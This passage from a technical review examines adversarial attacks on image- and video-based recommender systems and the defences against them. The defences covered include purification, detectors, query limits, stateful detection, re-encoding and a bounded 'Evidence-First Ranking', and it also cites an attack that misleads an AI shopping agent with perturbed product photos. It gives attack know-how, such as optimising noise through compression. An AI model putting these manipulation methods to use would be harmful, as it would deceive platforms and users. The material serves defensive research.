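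| Pictures | No defence | AMR | Reconstruction | Reconstruction and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4261 | 0.4265 | 0.4260 | 0.4257 |
| FGSM | 0.0286 | 0.0262 | 0.4103 | 0.4090 |
| PGD | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0892 | 0.2719 |

Reconstruction almost completely undoes the effect of FGSM and barely hurts performance on clean images. Under PGD, reconstruction alone leaves the ranking slightly worse than random, but adding random resizing restores the hit rate to 64% of its normal value. Joint training with the detector also helps. HR@10 under PGD with both reconstruction and resizing falls to 0.1661 without joint training.

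The paper also reports results for DVBPR, but they do not count as a separate test. Apart from rounding, every DVBPR figure is about 1.112 times the corresponding VBPR figure, on both datasets and under every attack. Results from two different models would not keep such a constant ratio.

### Results against promotion attacks

For targeted attacks, Yin and colleagues report the prediction shift, the average change in the attacked items' scores across all users. The next table gives the shift without and with the defence. TAaMR is the attack that changes an image's class label.

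| Attack | 4 units, undefended | 4 units, defended | 32 units, undefended | 32 units, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSA | 1.24 | 0.02 | 7.13 | 0.32 |
| EXPA | 1.19 | 0.02 | 8.03 | 0.30 |
| TAaMR with FGSM | 2.57 | 0.12 | 10.57 | 0.54 |
| TAaMR with PGD | 3.13 | 0.27 | 11.67 | 1.58 |

The defence removes between 86% and 98% of the shift, far better than compression did against INSA. But the version of INSA in this test seems weak. It is meant to maximise this average, yet TAaMR raises the average more at both budgets. Yin and colleagues also give no hit rates for these attacks, and average scores are a poor guide to hit rates. After cleaning, the strongest TAaMR pictures still cause a shift of 1.58, which is larger than INSA achieves with 4 units and no defence.

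The detector classified 88% to 97% of pictures correctly on men's clothing, depending on the strength of the noise. Half of the test pictures were attacked, far more than a real platform would see. At a noise strength of 16 units, the detector's accuracy was 94.6%. If that accuracy held for both attacked and unattacked pictures, and one upload in a thousand were an attack, the detector would catch about 95 attacks in 100,000 uploads and wrongly flag about 5,400 unattacked pictures. The platform could check flagged pictures more closely, but it could hardly reject them all automatically.

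Liu and Larson expect such an upload filter to work against INSA and EXPA if the platform knows the attack's exact settings. They doubt that anyone could build one for the semantic attack, whose pictures look like ordinary advertising.

### When the attacker knows about the cleaning

Yin and colleagues' attacker knows the interaction data, the pictures, the VBPR model and the extractor, but computes the noise as if there were no defence. This is a strange limit for an insider, because someone who can read the user vectors can probably read the denoiser too. With the denoiser in place, the chain rule gains one more factor:

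$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p}=g\,J_f\,J_T$$

Here $J_T$ is the denoiser's Jacobian, and $J_f$ is the extractor's Jacobian at the reconstructed picture. An insider can compute the product in one backward pass. An outside seller does not have the denoiser's weights but could train a similar network from the published description. Yin and colleagues tested neither case.

A defence may look stronger than it is if it has been tested only against attackers who do not know about it. Their noise is fitted to the pipeline without the defence, so almost any extra processing step spoils some of it. But an attacker who includes the new step in the optimisation may find other noise that survives. *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies compression as a way to clean images, notes that a defence's robustness is often overstated when it has not been tested against strong attacks tailored to it.

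Randomness can make a single computed gradient unreliable without making the model less vulnerable, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. This problem is called gradient masking, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that it can give a false sense of robustness. The warning applies to Yin and colleagues' results, where most of the recovery under PGD came from random resizing.

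*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether the attacker knows the defence. The target was not a recommender but an AI shopping agent that looks at a web page and picks one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64 units per pixel. An attacker who knows the defence optimises the noise through it. JPEG's rounding has no useful gradient, so this attacker uses the real compression in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The table gives the percentage of attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

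| Cleaning method | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| Diffusion model | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Diffusion model with stronger noise | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The diffusion methods add noise to the picture, then use an image generator to remove both the noise and the attack. They resist attacks much better than JPEG does, and the stronger version loses little even against an attacker who knows about the defence. It lowers accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the milder version. The test covered only 60 pages, and a longer or better attack could further lower the figures in the last column.

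An attacker does not need to know the exact JPEG quality setting a platform uses. In one test, Lin and colleagues added faint noise to photos to make the agent misread the text in them. When the photos were compressed at quality 20, the agent's accuracy was 66.9% with noise prepared for qualities between 60 and 95, and 57.1% with noise prepared for qualities between 10 and 95. A seller could do the same with EXPA by minimising the distance to the hook's features over a range of compression settings. This takes more computing time but no information from the platform.

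### Hiding scores and shortening rankings

Cohen and colleagues' grey-box attack depends on feedback, which a platform can restrict. For image classification, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* notes that a platform can easily block attacks that use class probabilities by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. Attackers who see only the label need far more queries, about 20,000 to 35,000 for two well-known attacks on undefended classifiers.

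Hiding the scores protects a recommender much less than it protects a classifier, because Cohen and colleagues' attack works almost as well when it uses only the full ranking. A tiny change in score can change an item's rank, whereas a slight change to a picture usually leaves its class label the same.

Cutting off the list after the top 1% more than halved the hit rate on Clothing, though the Electronics results were mixed. That cut-off still leaves thousands of items visible. A shop that showed only 100 would reveal much less, because the item would not appear in the list for most trial pictures. The experiments did not include a list that short, or one that shows ranks only in coarse groups. Filters could undermine the cut-off, because a seller who can narrow the list by category and price without changing the order can find an item that the main list hides.

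### Limiting picture changes

Cohen and colleagues' main attack makes 640 image updates, so a cap on image replacements would directly limit it. Under the earlier simplifying assumptions, a gradient estimate from ten trial pictures would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with the true gradient, compared with 0.56 for all 640. With a cap of ten, the seller's estimated direction would be little better than random, but they could still compare ten hooks.

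Freezing an item's picture once it gets its first interactions, as Liu and Larson suggest, would come too late to stop most of the probing. A new item that ranks far down the list attracts few clicks, so its seller could finish the trial uploads before the freeze begins. Limiting the number of picture changes from the first upload would work better, although it would also stop honest sellers from replacing a bad photo. The limit would have to apply to the seller rather than the listing, or an attacker could delete the item and list it again.

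Even a strict cap on uploads might not prevent an attack if the platform shows a long ranking. Under VBPR, one user's scores for cold items differ mainly because of the items' pictures, which are public. A seller could run the extractor on the pictures of thousands of other sellers' cold items, note how those items rank for one account, and look for the direction in feature space that best explains the order. This would estimate $g$ without any trial uploads. Cohen and colleagues did not try this, and it would be harder on a site where most visible items have a sales history. If it worked, the platform could counter it by showing a shorter ranking.

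### Spotting series of near-identical uploads

A platform can also try to detect an attacker's probing. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this for image classifiers. A single adversarial image may be hard to recognise, but an attacker usually sends a long series of very similar ones. The defence records past queries and raises an alarm when a new query's similarity to them passes a threshold. The platform can then reject the query or ban the account.

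*Blacklight* (2020) replaced the learned similarity measure with fast image fingerprints. It also criticised the earlier method for resetting after each alarm, which let a persistent attacker continue from other accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

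Attackers have since found ways to evade Blacklight. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* tested attacks that first measure how much random noise makes their queries look unrelated. They fooled an ImageNet classifier protected by Blacklight on 35% or 55% of 20 images, depending on the attack, though they needed about 23,000 or 41,000 queries. Blacklight also raised alarms on 196 of 200 harmless series of camera stills.

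The 2026 method adds a second check to avoid such false alarms. Once it finds a series of similar images, it tests whether the classifier's confidence drifts over time, which happens when each query builds on the last. The method raised no alarms on the camera stills and detected attacks after an average of 20 queries on the small CIFAR10 images and 45 on ImageNet.

These results come from image classifiers, but the basic idea should also suit a marketplace, because few honest sellers replace a photo with dozens of almost identical versions, as Cohen and colleagues' attack does. An alarm after 45 uploads would stop the attack during the second of its 20 steps. The drift test would probably work less well, because the 32 trial pictures within a step are random variations that do not build on one another.

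A marketplace would also have to decide which pictures to compare. Many honest sellers use the same manufacturer's photo, so comparing all uploads would cause false alarms. Comparing only successive photos of one listing avoids this but misses an attacker who spreads trial pictures across many listings or accounts.

### Attacks that need no feedback

Query limits do not affect an attacker who computes the picture entirely offline. EXPA uses no score, rank or user data, so the seller can finish the picture before opening an account. The platform then receives one photo for a new item and has no earlier version to compare it with. The same holds for TAaMR and for an insider who has copied the head's parameters.

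Without feedback, an outside seller may choose a bad hook, as happened in Liu and Larson's test on Tradesy. A platform can make such mistakes more common by hiding ranks, but sellers still see their own sales. A seller who lists many products with different hooks can eventually learn which pictures work.

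## A short-video test of re-encoded uploads and bounded packaging

Video platforms routinely re-encode uploads, whereas a shop would have to choose to compress its product photos as a defence. Wang and colleagues measured how much of an attack survives re-encoding. They also retested AMR and UAT-MC, which train a recommender on perturbed features, against edits that a video's creator could make, and proposed a ranker with a fixed limit on how much a cover or title can change a video's score.

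### A ranker for unwatched videos

The ranker passes a video's cover, title and sampled frames through a frozen public encoder, either CLIP ViT-B/32 or SigLIP so400m. It also encodes any words that text-recognition software finds on the cover. A small trained network combines the encodings into an item vector $z_i$, and a second network turns the last 20 videos in a user's history into a user vector $h_u$. Both vectors have 128 entries and length one, and the score is their inner product, $s_{u,i}=h_u^{\top}z_i$.

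Wang and colleagues call a video's cover and title the packaging, and its frames the body. They trained one ranker on the packaging alone, one on the body alone, and a full ranker on both.

The main dataset is MicroLens-100K, which contains 719,405 comments by 100,000 users on 19,738 short videos. Ni, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Content-Driven Micro-Video Recommendation Dataset at Scale*, collected it from a platform that publishes comments but hides clicks and likes, so a comment counts as a sign of interest. Wang and colleagues created cold videos by removing every interaction with 1,000 videos from the training data. This left 38,776 test cases, each a user's comment on one of those videos.

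These videos are cold only in the experiment. They have about 39 comments each, slightly more than the average video in the set, and Ni and colleagues mainly collected videos that already had more than 100 positive interactions. A real platform also receives many uploads that hardly anyone wants to watch, and the data provide little evidence of how well a ranker keeps those uploads low in its rankings.

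### The simulated platform channel

The experiments pass each edited upload through a simulated platform channel, which compresses it with H.264, a common video format, and rescales it to a width between 540 and 1,080 pixels. Half the time, the channel also crops the picture to the upright 9:16 shape of a phone screen. It then applies JPEG compression at a quality between 60 and 90. The settings are random, so a creator cannot know exactly how a particular upload will be changed.

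The strength of the H.264 compression depends on the constant rate factor, which the simulated channel draws from 23 to 35. According to the *H.264 Video Encoding Guide* for FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video tool, the default is 23 and sensible values run from 17 to 28. Adding 6 roughly halves the file size, so a video at 35 takes up about a quarter of the space it would at 23. The channel therefore always compresses at least as much as the default, and sometimes much more than the guide recommends.

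Real platforms may keep several versions of the same video. Meta, for example, encodes each upload in several ways so that playback can adapt to the viewer's connection. Re-encoding protects a recommender only if the feature extractor takes a compressed version as input. If the platform computes features from the original file, the attacker's noise reaches the extractor intact, even if viewers see a heavily compressed version.

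### Pixel noise after re-encoding

Wang and colleagues measure success on a cohort of users who share an interest unrelated to the video, such as gaming fans for a cooking video. Reach is the share of the cohort for whom the video enters the top 500. A randomly placed video would have a reach of 2.5%.

The test included a white-box pixel attack that used SigLIP features on 60 videos, with two cohorts for each. The attack's reach was 91.5% before the channel and 0.6% after it. Unedited videos in the main experiment had a reach of 1.5%, so the noise that survived seems not to have helped.

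However, Wang and colleagues do not state whether the attacker optimised the noise through the channel. They also give neither the pixel budget nor the optimiser. An attacker who expects re-encoding would draw $K$ random versions of the channel, $T_1,\dots,T_K$, and maximise the average score after processing:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{u,i}\big(T_k(p+\delta)\big)$$

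This favours noise that survives many settings. If the attacker did not account for re-encoding, the drop to 0.6% shows only that noise not designed to survive it is fragile.

Video codecs round their values, as JPEG does, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. *COVER* (2026), a method for embedding watermarks that survive video compression, uses blurring and resizing as the substitute and sometimes adds a little noise to imitate coding errors. An attacker could do the same without knowing which codec the platform uses.

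Experiments on other systems show how much this preparation can matter. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) attacked ImageBind, a public encoder that places images, text and sound in one vector space. The attack changed images by up to 16 units per pixel to make them match unrelated descriptions. JPEG compression cut its success rate from 100% to 5%. When the attack took JPEG into account, it succeeded on 88% of images after compression.

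Noise can also survive video compression. In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues attacked detectors that label video frames as real or fake. Against one detector, an ordinary white-box attack succeeded on 99.85% of frames in uncompressed videos but only 58.46% after each frame was JPEG-compressed. An attack averaged over random blurring, noise, shifts and resizing still succeeded on about 98% after compression. Under H.264 at a compression setting of 40, it succeeded on 80.39%.

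Part of that improvement came from using more noise. The averaged attack changed pixels by about 3 units, compared with 1 for the ordinary attack. When Hussain and colleagues compared the two at about 2 units, the averaged attack had a success rate of 85% after JPEG compression, and the ordinary attack had 75%.

*Keep It Real* found that JPEG offers almost no protection to an ImageNet classifier when the attacker adapts to it. Accuracy fell to 5.19% with changes of 4 units per pixel and to 0.24% with 8. Neural codecs that fill in realistic detail did better. The best kept 39% accuracy at 4 units and 21% at 8, but only 8% at 16. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of noise that people add to their own photos to block face recognition, likewise describes methods that move the noise into frequency bands that survive recompression.

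All of these attacks had easier targets than a place in the top 500 of nearly 20,000 videos, and none went through the same sequence of steps as Wang and colleagues' channel. A prepared pixel attack on their ranker would probably do better than 0.6%, but how much better is hard to guess.

### REAP: edits that viewers can see

Wang and colleagues contrast the pixel attack with REAP, which changes only things that a creator can edit openly. It can put a caption or sticker on the cover, recolour or crop it, and add three hashtags to the title. A language model proposes about 280 captions per cohort, based on the titles of videos popular with that cohort. The attack needs no gradient and treats the ranker as an opaque black box:

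1. Sample 120 combinations of edits.
2. Process each one with four random draws of the channel, and average the video's rank over 500 users from the cohort.
3. Take the best combination and spend 80 more trials adjusting the position, size and colour of its parts. The optimiser, CMA-ES, tries random variations and moves towards those that work best.
4. Measure the result on 1,000 other users from the cohort, with new draws of the channel.

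The gain is the average improvement in rank as a percentage of the catalogue, so one point is about 200 places in MicroLens-100K. The targets were 300 cold videos, each promoted to three cohorts. The first two columns below are for packaging-only rankers. The hybrid ranker also learns a separate vector for each warm video from past behaviour.

| | CLIP | SigLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAP gain | 34.3 | 32.0 | 19.3 |
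| Gain with random words | 26.3 | 25.7 | 12.2 |
| Gain among users outside the target cohorts | 26.2 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| Reach before and after REAP | 1.1% → 17.0% | 1.5% → 15.2% | 1.7% → 7.9% |

With SigLIP, REAP moves a video up by about 6,300 places and makes it ten times as likely to enter a targeted user's top 500. The random-word row repeats the search with words unrelated to the cohort. This control gains 25.7 of the 32.0 points, so only about a fifth of the gain depends on choosing words that suit the audience. Most of it comes from finding visible edits that make the ranker place the video higher for almost everyone.

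The attack depends on the search, because adding just any text does not work. When Wang and colleagues repeated a video's own title on its cover, the packaging-only ranker moved the video down by 8.5 points for users who had actually commented on it. Most of the search's benefit comes from the first 120 samples, which achieve 28.4 points with SigLIP. The later fine-tuning adds only 3.6.

Testing 200 candidates with REAP's search on a live platform would require at least 200 uploads, and the creator would also have to see how each one ranks for 500 people.

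A creator can avoid querying the real ranker by running the search on a substitute. Edits chosen this way still gained 24.0 points on the real ranker, three-quarters of the full gain. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the substitute used the same encoder or training data, so the result doesn't show how much a creator would need to know about the real ranker. But a creator might be able to build a good substitute for a platform like this one, because the encoders are public and Ni and colleagues gathered all the comments from public web pages. A creator who collected those comments could train their own head on much of the platform's behavioural data.

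### Why words on a cover matter

CLIP and similar models often respond to words in a picture as if they described the object shown. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. Models then classified each photo as either the object or the word on the note. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 was correct 96.47% of the time when the word was covered up, but 60.81% when it was visible. SigLIP so400m's accuracy fell less, from 99.74% to 84.07%.

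A small part of CLIP appears to cause this. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the effect to specialised attention heads in the second half of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about written words to its output. Switching them off improved accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

This would probably not stop REAP. SigLIP is much harder than CLIP to mislead with written words, yet the attack gains nearly as much on it (32.0 points, compared with 34.3 on CLIP). The ranker also receives the caption as recognised text and the hashtags as part of the title, so the words can also reach it as text. When Wang and colleagues masked all text on the cover, REAP still gained 29.6 points, compared with 33.2 for the packaging-only ranker on the same 100 videos.

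### Retesting AMR and UAT-MC

The defence tests use the full ranker, which takes both packaging and body as input. REAP gains 29.2 points on this ranker, slightly less than the 32.0 it gains on the packaging-only ranker.

Two measures describe recommendation quality. NDCG@10 rewards a ranker for placing a user's held-out video near the top. With one relevant video at rank $r$, a test case contributes

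$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}\ \text{ if } r\le 10, \qquad 0\ \text{ otherwise},$$

and NDCG@10 is the average over all cases. First place therefore counts 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. Wang and colleagues compute it for warm videos. For cold ones they use Recall@100, the share of cases in which the video that the user commented on appears in the top 100 of the whole catalogue.

| Ranker (SigLIP) | NDCG@10 | Cold Recall@100 | REAP gain | Reach before and after |
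|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, undefended | 0.0475 | 0.1133 | 29.2 | 1.6% → 12.8% |
| Full, AMR | 0.0304 | 0.1485 | 2.4 | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| Full, UAT-MC | 0.0413 | 0.1418 | 16.5 | 1.1% → 3.4% |
| Full, strategic training | 0.0409 | 0.1135 | 16.4 | 1.5% → 3.7% |
| Body only | 0.0210 | 0.1697 | 0.0 | 2.9% → 2.9% |

AMR almost eliminates the attack's gain but lowers NDCG@10 by 36%. UAT-MC removes less than half of the gain and lowers NDCG@10 by 13%, which is within the range of losses that Xian and colleagues found with a different quality measure.

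AMR probably works here because its training perturbs only the packaging features, which teaches the ranker to disregard them and rely on the body instead. To test how strongly each ranker responds to the body, Wang and colleagues replaced half of a video with footage popular in the target cohort. This raised the video by 9.8 points under the undefended ranker, 24.6 under AMR and 23.6 under the body-only ranker. In Liu and Larson's tests, a cold product's picture was the only useful information about it, so a ranker trained with AMR had nothing else to rely on.

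Wang and colleagues tried to develop a better defence of this kind, called strategic training. They prepared 12 REAP edits for each of 8,000 pairs of a warm video and an unrelated cohort. Every three epochs, they used the current model to find the most effective edit for each pair, then trained the model with a penalty for any increase or decrease in the cohort's average score. Strategic training reduced the gain about as much as UAT-MC did, with about the same drawbacks.

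The penalty has to apply to both increases and decreases. When it applied only to increases, the model learned to recognise edited covers and mark them down. REAP's gain became negative, but an honest creator who repeated the title on the cover also lost 39.6 points. With the two-sided penalty, that creator lost 6.7 points. The same edit loses 10.3 points under the undefended ranker, so the defence did not introduce this harm.

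In another test, REAP used keywords and fonts it had not used before. Strategic training cut the gain from 17.9 to 10.0 points, but the gain was 18.9 with AMR and 19.5 with UAT-MC. It's surprising that AMR nearly stops the ordinary attack but does nothing against this weaker one, especially since it isn't trained on either. This may be because the AMR and UAT-MC results here come from packaging-only rankers, for which Wang and colleagues chose a perturbation budget five times smaller. Those versions barely reduced the ordinary attack either (30.4 and 30.2 points, compared with 32.0 without a defence).

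Wang and colleagues conclude that a ranker cannot become insensitive to packaging without making worse recommendations. Their hybrid ranker is a partial exception. Strategic training cut the gain from packaging to 4.8 points, down from 20.5, and lowered NDCG@10 by only 1%, though cold recall fell by 5%. The hybrid probably relies less on packaging to rank warm videos because it has learned vectors for them, so the platform loses less by ignoring packaging.

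### Capping the effect of packaging

The body-only ranker finds cold videos better than any other ranker in the table, but it ranks warm ones poorly. Evidence-First Ranking (EFR) therefore keeps the usual ranker for warm videos and uses a new one that relies mainly on the body for cold videos.

For a cold video, EFR samples 16 frames across its whole length and blurs out any text in them. It averages their SigLIP or CLIP features and turns the result into a vector $b_i$ of length one. The packaging can only add a small correction:

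$$z_i = b_i + \gamma\,q\,r, \qquad 0\le q\le 1, \qquad \lVert r\rVert_2\le 1$$

Here $r$ is a vector that a small network computes from the packaging, rescaled to have length at most one. The gate $q$ compares the packaging with the frames and can shrink the correction when the two don't match. The platform chooses the cap $\gamma$.

The bound takes two lines to prove. The user vector $h_u$ has length one, and the inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so

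$$s_{u,i}-h_u^{\top}b_i=\gamma\,q\,h_u^{\top}r$$

$$\lvert\gamma\,q\,h_u^{\top}r\rvert\le\gamma\,q\,\lVert h_u\rVert_2\lVert r\rVert_2\le\gamma$$

If the body alone scores 0.60 and $\gamma$ is 0.02, the score stays between 0.58 and 0.62 for any cover and title. Replacing the worst packaging with the best can therefore raise the score by up to $2\gamma$.

The proof holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or the size of the edit. An insider who can read every parameter may find packaging that fully opens the gate and aligns $r$ with one user's vector. This packaging would reach the bound but could not exceed it, because the rescaling happens after the network processes the packaging. The same bound applies to adversarial noise on the cover, even if the noise survives the channel. AMR and UAT-MC do not guarantee a bound of this kind.

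The platform still has to combine warm and cold videos in one list, and scores from two models are not comparable. EFR has each ranker order the whole catalogue, then places warm videos by their percentile in the warm ranking and cold videos by their percentile in the cold ranking. A cold video in the top 3% of the cold ranking goes above a warm one in the top 4% of the warm ranking. When Wang and colleagues merged standardised scores instead, cold videos filled 46% of the top ten places and NDCG@10 fell by 34%.

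With percentile merging, the score bound also gives a bound on rank. For each user, the platform gives the video its highest possible score, $h_u^{\top}b_i+\gamma$, and counts how many videos still score higher. No packaging can rank the video above the position this count gives. Averaging over a cohort gives the certified gain, an upper limit on what any packaging edit could achieve in that cohort.

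### Choosing the cap

The next table shows the results on MicroLens-100K with SigLIP. A cap of zero means that cold videos are ranked by their body alone.

| | NDCG@10 | Cold Recall@100 | REAP gain | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0469 | 0.1133 | 29.2 | none |
| γ = 0 | 0.0454 | 0.1637 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| γ = 0.02 | 0.0451 | 0.1699 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| γ = 0.05 | 0.0452 | 0.1684 | 10.9 | 16.4 |
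| γ = 0.1 | 0.0458 | 0.1556 | 17.4 | 27.7 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.0465 | 0.1408 | 23.4 | 38.8 |

At $\gamma=0.02$, EFR cuts REAP's gain by 81% and raises cold recall by half, from 0.1133 to 0.170, while NDCG@10 falls by only 4%. The attack gains more than 20 points for 69% of the video–cohort pairs without the defence, but no more than 12 points for any pair with it.

Many videos have similar scores, so even an increase capped at 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1, can move a video past about 1,500 others, which is equivalent to the certified gain of 7.5 points. The certificate is fairly tight, at 1.4 times the gain that REAP found. Part of the gap exists because the bound assumes the best possible packaging for each user separately, whereas all users see the same cover and title.

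The cap has to be very small to be useful. Wang and colleagues chose $\gamma=0.1$ before seeing any results for EFR, but at that setting REAP gains 17.4 points, slightly more than it gains against UAT-MC. On these data, a platform worried about manipulation could set the cap to zero and lose almost no cold recall, which is 0.1637 without the packaging and at best 0.1699 with it.

Some of the improvement in cold recall may come from ranking all cold videos higher rather than from matching them better to users. At $\gamma=0.02$, unedited target videos have a reach of 3.3% in unrelated cohorts, twice their reach under the undefended ranker. Frame sampling could also affect this, since all cold videos have frames from their whole length but most warm ones have only five frames from the first few seconds.

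The benefit for cold videos did not appear in a second data set, ShortVideo, which has 8,779 videos from another platform. At the same cap, EFR cut REAP's gain from 31.6 to 5.0 points with SigLIP, but cold recall stayed at 0.035. With CLIP, recall fell from 0.0294 to 0.0247. EFR's protection therefore seems to hold more widely than its improvement in quality.

### Attacks the bound does not cover

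The certificate assumes the body of the video stays the same. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who splices in footage from a video popular with the target cohort. Against a ranker that uses only the body, replacing 5% of the running time gained 3.4 points, and replacing half gained 23.9. EFR's results are close to these. A ranker should respond to a real change of content, so the platform would need another way to recognise stolen footage.

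A white-box attacker could also add adversarial noise to the frames. The frames' features come from a public encoder, and the cap does not limit the body's share of the score. The channel is the only barrier, so the attack's success depends on whether noise optimised through the channel would survive it. Wang and colleagues did not test this attack on EFR. Text in the frames could cause a similar problem if the detector fails to find and blur it.

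EFR also protects a video only during cold start. Once people have interacted with the video, the ordinary ranker takes over, and it still uses the packaging as input. A creator could upload an honest cover and replace it later, unless the platform freezes covers, as Liu and Larson suggested for product photos.

The body of some videos, such as static slideshows, may contain too little information to rank them well. Wang and colleagues suggest a larger cap on packaging for these videos, which would also give manipulated packaging more influence. Their version ignores sound and speech.

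None of the tests ran on a live platform, and the channel was simulated. The system also had no second-stage ranker. Adding one might reduce REAP's gain, or increase it if the ranker also takes the packaging as input.

The approach would be harder to use in an online shop. A video is separate from the cover that advertises it, but a seller's photos often both advertise the product and show what it is, so the platform may have no independent evidence for ranking a new item.
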